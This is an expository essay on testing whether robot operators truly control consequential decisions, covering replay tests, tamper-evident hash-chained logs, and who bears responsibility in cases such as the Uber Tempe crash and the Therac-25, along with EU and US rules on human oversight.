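The influence score can't distinguish an operator who obeys the software from one who independently reaches the same answer. If an operator picks each vial from the raw video before seeing the software's choice, and the two choices match 99% of the time, the score is still 0.08, although the operator made every choice.

Replaying logged grasps in simulation can show whether the operator's choice affected what the robot did. The assessor loads the starting state of a logged grasp and the same software version into a simulator, and changes only the operator's choice of vial. Suppose the operator and the software agreed on all 200 logged grasps, so the influence score is 0 (the figures are invented). If the simulated robot switches vials in 196 of the 200 replays, the operator controlled the choice and agreed with the software. If it switches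 in only six, the operator's choice hardly mattered. The assessor should also run some replays with nothing changed, because software with a random element may switch vials even when the operator's choice stays the same.

A recorded operator can't react, so once the simulated robot turns a different way, the rest of the recorded hand movements no longer make sense. The replay should end soon after the decision, or a live operator should take over. The simulator may also leave out something that matters on the real robot, such as glare on the glass, so the assessor should repeat some of the changed choices on the real arm with harmless vials.

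Replay would also miss the problem with Arm A. Its operator's choice always determines the vial, so the arm would get a perfect result even though the software had hidden the crack. To catch this, the assessor could show the same scene to one group of operators as a diagram and to another as raw video. If the two groups choose different vials, the display is affecting the decision.

Engineers already replay logs to find out why a robot failed. Jiang and colleagues went further and simulated what their tunnel robot would have done after each intervention. Measuring an operator's authority by changing choices is still a proposal.

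### Altered logs, software updates and the choice of tester

A company that could lose a dispute over a log has a reason to alter it. Engineers can detect such changes with an established method called a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from a record, and each new record includes the hash of the one before, so an altered record no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. *NovaFabric* (2026), which applies the method to AI agents, credits its origin to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. Winfield and colleagues' draft standard specifies only a simple checksum, which detects accidental damage, but someone who edits a record can recalculate its checksum.

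In *Traceable World State*, Li (2026) built a hash chain for a robot's records of its surroundings. In 103 simulated runs of a humanoid robot, the chain detected all 412 deliberate corruptions and increased storage by less than 2%. The prototype is too slow for joystick commands, since writing 500 records one at a time took 52 seconds. More importantly, someone who replaces the whole log can calculate a new chain that looks valid.

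The remedy is to give the latest hash after each mission to an outsider who has no stake in the result. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's protected cloud logs depend on trust in Amazon, so they don't help if Amazon is a party to the dispute. A hash also can't show whether the robot recorded false data, so the assessor should compare some entries with independent video.

A software update can invalidate earlier test results by changing the speed limit, α or the list of objects the software recognizes. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) leave open how often to retest, but mention updates and staff changes as possible triggers.

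A reasonable rule would base how often each test is repeated on how much work it takes. Scripted override tests and replays take little enough work to repeat after every update. Seeded-fault trials need people, so the assessor could repeat them only when an update changes the display, the timing or the software's error rate. This includes updates that lower the error rate, because operators may check less when errors become rare. The assessor should compare each update with the version that last passed the full set of tests, since α could otherwise rise through a series of small changes that each look harmless.

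Choosing who runs the tests involves a trade-off. The manufacturer has the software and the simulator but wants the robot to pass. The buyer has the operators who will do the work but may not have access to the software's commands. Langer and colleagues add that trials of human oversight require expertise in psychology or human–computer interaction, which a robotics laboratory may lack.

It would make sense for the manufacturer to run the scripted tests while an independent assessor watches, and for the assessor to design the faults and test the buyer's own operators with them. Developers shouldn't choose the faults, because they tend to choose errors they have already thought of. The assessor should set the pass marks in advance, because almost any arrangement can be justified as adequate afterwards.

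Such trials take a lot of work. Langer and colleagues contrast them with checklists, which take little work but which a robot may pass merely because it has a stop button. They suggest combining the two. For a robot, a checklist is probably enough for minor decisions, so the full trials can be kept for consequential ones.

### A one-page record

The record applies to one robot with one software version and one set of limits. If the operator controls every consequential decision except one, an accurate label names the exception, such as "teleoperated, except for the choice of grip point". A robot that doesn't qualify as teleoperated may still be safe and useful, and "supervised" may describe it better.

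| Entry | What would justify the label "teleoperated" |
|---|---|
| Robot, software version and settings | They match those in the tests |
| Consequential decisions | The record lists them all, and none is delegated |
| Log | It holds all three commands, α, the display and synchronised times |
| α | The operator can always reverse the robot, and letting go of the controls doesn't start an action that matters |
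| Delay and speed | The record gives the longest permitted delay around the whole loop and the highest permitted speed |
| Override test | A stop, an opposite push and a change of target all work within the window, in at least 59 runs each without a failure |
| Seeded faults | The miss rate is below a limit set in advance for the harm at stake, and the record includes false stops |
| Influence score | The record gives it for each decision, with no pass mark |
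| Replay | Changing the operator's choice nearly always changes the outcome |
| Limits the operator can't override | The record lists them, and operators can describe them |
| Tester and log | Someone independent chose the faults, and an outsider holds the hashes |
| Expiry | The record names the changes to software, staff or equipment that require a new test |

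## Who is responsible when the operator could not intervene

Suppose an override test finds that a stop command takes effect only after the gripper has touched the cracked vial, and the laboratory keeps using the arm. If the arm then injures somebody, the operator will have been at the controls but unable to prevent it. The test record would be good evidence in the operator's favour, but people often assign blame before anyone checks the records.

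### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology in a similar way. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, even if they had little control, and the technology's reputation is preserved.

One of Elish's examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so they inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. News coverage focused on human error. Like the operator of Arm A, the plant operators were able to act but lacked the information they needed to judge the situation.

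The other main example is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up, which stalled the aircraft. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American headlines focused on the pilots, although the French investigators had also listed the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training among the causes.

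Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the takeover then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. A robot with a stop button and a nominal half-second veto could put its operator in the same position.

The Air France pilots had more than four minutes to react, though, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to do so. Her term "moral crumple zone" therefore covers people who could have acted but had poor support, as well as people who could do nothing. An assessor should distinguish between them, because only the second group has a complete defence. Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a few selected accidents can't show how often the pattern occurs.

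### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

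| Time before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", losing track of her path at each change | Looks down |
| 1.2 s | Recognizes an emergency and holds back braking for a second, with no alert | Looks up about 0.2 s later |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Faces the road |
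| 0.02 s | Hands over the steering | Turns the wheel |

The driver, Vasquez, had the authority to stop the car and enough time to use it. The case would fit Elish's idea perfectly if the alert had been her only information, since nobody can react to a sound and stop a car in 0.2 seconds. But she could also see the road, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez had spent about a third of the driving time looking down, and records showed a television programme streaming on her phone. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

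The investigators also found many problems at Uber. About five months before the crash, the company had removed the second operator from its test cars. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking active and ideal sensors. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

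The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and the company's weak risk assessment, supervision and protection against complacency as contributing factors. Visual Expert, an accident-analysis website, finds this inconsistent with the board's own findings. The criticism has some force, because the board also found that people are very poor at monitoring automation and called prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. But the board's job is to prevent accidents, not to assign fault. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of company decisions, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

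Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family (FreightWaves, *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*).

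The Uber crash is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone. Someone who watches television while supervising a car on a public road deserves some of the blame. But Uber designed a job that people do badly, removed the safeguards around it and rarely checked how its drivers did it, and only the driver was convicted.

### The Therac-25

It is hard to find a surgical or field-robot case in which a court punished an operator who had no chance to intervene. The nearest medical case is the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain wrong sequence of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error indicating that it hadn't. The technician then gave the dose again, with no way of knowing about the first one except from the patient's reports of pain.

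These operators had less control than anyone at Three Mile Island or in Uber's car, yet they largely escaped blame. Patients and families sued the manufacturer, and a newspaper headline blamed a computer mistake. Elish suggests two reasons why the operators were spared. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The machine had also clearly failed to work as designed, whereas the reactor and the airliner had mostly worked as intended.

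If Elish is right, an operator is most likely to be blamed unfairly when the robot meets its specification. If an arm follows its arbitration rule exactly and overrules the operator at α = 0.8, an investigator will find no defect unless somebody questions the rule itself.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and governments in the debate on autonomous weapons began to demand "meaningful human control" before anyone had worked out what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, called tracking and tracing.

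Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a system tracks a reason only if its behaviour would be different if the reason were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It was tracking the background, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

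Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understands both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for it. In one of the paper's examples, programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, although everyone has behaved reasonably from their own point of view.

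People may also be responsible for an accident because of a choice they made well before it. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. In the Uber case, the driver would be responsible for choosing to play a video at work, and the managers for choosing to leave one person alone in the car.

### The operator who presses the final button

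The software on a bomb-disposal robot picks which bag to target, and the operator then fires the disruptor. To check whether the robot's behavior tracks the operator's reasons, an assessor can change one fact at a time. If a child runs onto the concourse, the operator holds fire, so the timing of the shot responds to the operator's reasons. If the bomb is in the left bag instead of the right one, the robot should aim left, but whether it does depends entirely on the scan, because the operator sees only the chosen bag. Software that detects explosives would pass this test, but software that has learned to pick the larger bag could fail it even after months of correct choices.

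Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to respond to the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers instead of its operator, so a delegated decision can satisfy the tracking condition. Meaningful human control is therefore different from operator authority. If the scan is good and the right people understand it, the robot may be under meaningful human control even though its operator decides very little. Such a robot should not be described as either teleoperated or out of control.

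The bag robot probably fails the tracing condition. The operator knows that people will blame whoever fired, but may not know when the scan goes wrong. The engineer knows when it goes wrong, but assumes that the operator checks. One remedy is to show the operator both bags and teach them how the scan fails. Another is for a commander to study the test results and formally accept responsibility for using the robot. The commander would then be mainly responsible for a wrong choice of bag, even though the operator pressed the button.

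The operator still has a duty to check beforehand whether the equipment will let them do the job properly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss this duty for pilots, who may be responsible for an accident if they skipped the check. They add that designers must not make the check impossible or unduly difficult. A screen that hides the second bag fails this requirement.

### Whether anyone can measure it

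The tracking and tracing conditions are both hard to turn into a pass-or-fail test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count, which reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds that tracing gets harder when several people and several simpler components contribute to one outcome.

Researchers have replied by breaking the conditions into smaller parts. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio) works on turning tracking into design requirements for cars that switch between human and automated driving. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that developers can act on. Roughly, these require that the system has morally justified limits on where it operates, that people and the system have adequate models of each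 other, that people's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system, and that the system's actions link clearly to people who know they are responsible.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a 2025 interview study in which Suryana and colleagues applied tracking and tracing to the experiences of 103 Tesla users. The study identified specific failures, such as gaps between what drivers expected and what the car did, but gave no overall score.

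George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 people in a driving simulator where the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In one mode, driver and software steered at the same time. In the other, the software stopped steering when the driver applied more than a slight force to the wheel. The more the driver's and software's steering forces conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. This link between a feeling and a measurement is useful, but the ratings describe only how drivers perceive their control. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method.

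Assessors can test a robot more directly. Replaying a mission with a different operator choice tests whether the robot tracks that choice, and swapping the positions of the cracked and intact vials tests whether it tracks the crack. To test tracing, an assessor could ask the person who has accepted responsibility to predict what the robot will do in twenty awkward situations, then run them. Someone who gets half of them wrong doesn't understand the system, even if they have signed a document accepting responsibility.

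No test can settle whose reasons should take priority when they conflict. For example, a robot may follow every movement of the operator's hand and break the hospital's safety policy, or it may enforce the policy against an operator who has a good reason to depart from it. Employers and lawmakers should decide which reasons take priority. This is a gap in the theory, but we can still measure how closely a robot follows each party's reasons, just as we can measure a car's speed even though somebody has to choose the speed limit.

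### What the law asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

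This nearly summarizes what an assessor should test, but it contains no response times or catch rates. A manufacturer could argue that a stop button satisfies it even if the command usually arrives too late, though the word "effectively" gives a regulator grounds to disagree.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as software for recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Coverage of robots is uneven:

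- **Surgical robots.** The Act covers one if its AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs certification by an outside body. A simple tremor filter whose rules people wrote in full probably isn't an AI system in the Act's sense.
- **Delivery and inspection robots.** As adopted in 2024, the Act covered AI safety components in some machines. The 2026 amendment revised how the Act fits together with machinery law, so manufacturers need to work from the amended text.
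- **Bomb-disposal robots.** The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A police robot doesn't fall under that exclusion automatically.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific about remote supervision. Where an autonomous mobile machine needs a remote supervisor, the machine must give that person a complete and accurate view of its operation and movement, and alert them to present or impending danger that requires them to act. It must not operate when the supervisory function is off. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. The regulation therefore protects the supervisor's authority to stop the machine but gives them no say in how it carries out its task.

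The regulation excludes machines specially designed for military or police use. Both laws may therefore offer little protection when police use a purpose-built bomb-disposal robot, even though a wrong choice in that work can kill someone.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires weapon systems to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It also calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. A robot that breaks up bombs probably isn't a weapon system under the directive.

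*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) notes that some people prefer the American wording, "appropriate human judgment", to "meaningful human control". The American wording is looser in one respect, since a commander can exercise judgment hours before an attack by deciding where and when to use a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept control exercised in advance, but only if somebody properly understands the weapon. The American directive requires training and realistic testing, which help people gain that understanding, but it does not specify how much judgment is appropriate.

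### Who should pay

None of these rules settles who compensates an injured person. There are four main options.

| Who pays | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Gives the operator a reason to stay alert | Unfair if the operator couldn't intervene, and few operators could afford it |
| Employer | Chooses the robot, staffing, training and workload | May not know what the software does |
| Manufacturer | Sets α, the display and the speed limits | Can't prevent every misuse |
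| All three, by measured control | Matches blame to the power to prevent harm | Needs good logs, tests and expensive experts |

The strongest argument for making the employer or manufacturer pay is that they can change the conditions that cause accidents. In a hypothetical example, a robot causes €1 million of harm once in 1,000 missions, or €1,000 per mission on average. A ten-second pause before each grasp would reduce this to once in 5,000 missions, or €200 per mission, but would cost €300 per mission in lost time. A company that pays for all the harm will add the pause, because it saves €800 per mission for €300. If the operator has to pay 70% of the harm, the company saves only €240, which is less than the pause costs, so it has no financial reason to add it. The operator would benefit from the pause but can't alter the robot.

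European law is moving towards holding the manufacturer responsible. New product liability rules treat software as a product, and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. It is still open to argument whether a robot is defective if it works as specified but gives its operator too little time to intervene.

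Manufacturers can also owe duties to the employer. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington State Supreme Court held that the maker of the da Vinci robot had a duty to warn the hospital that bought it, and that warning the surgeon was not enough. The surgeon steered the instruments himself, so the decision doesn't settle who is liable when software chooses the robot's movements. But the court recognized that a hospital decides who may use a robot and with what training. *Surgery 4.0* likewise favours sharing responsibility among surgeons, institutions and manufacturers.

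Dividing responsibility by measured control seems the fairest approach, but its fairness depends on what the court measures. Douer and Meyer's influence score would be a poor choice, because an operator who approves everything without looking scores zero and would bear no responsibility. A better measure is what an attentive operator could have done with the same screen, delay and workload. If trained operators catch 90% of similar faults planted in tests, the operator who missed this one should have to explain why, but if they catch only 5%, responsibility lies mainly with whoever designed the job. By that standard, Vasquez and Uber would each bear a substantial share of responsibility for the crash in Tempe.

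Criminal punishment needs a stricter test than compensation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of civil liability require only a fairly simple causal link, whereas criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An operator who had 122 milliseconds to use a veto had no opportunity to intervene, and convicting them would not help prevent another accident.

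While the law remains unsettled, operators can ask their employer before the first mission for the inventory of decisions and a written promise to cover any claim arising from a decision the inventory lists as delegated. If the employer refuses, it either doesn't know what the robot decides or expects the operator to answer for those decisions.
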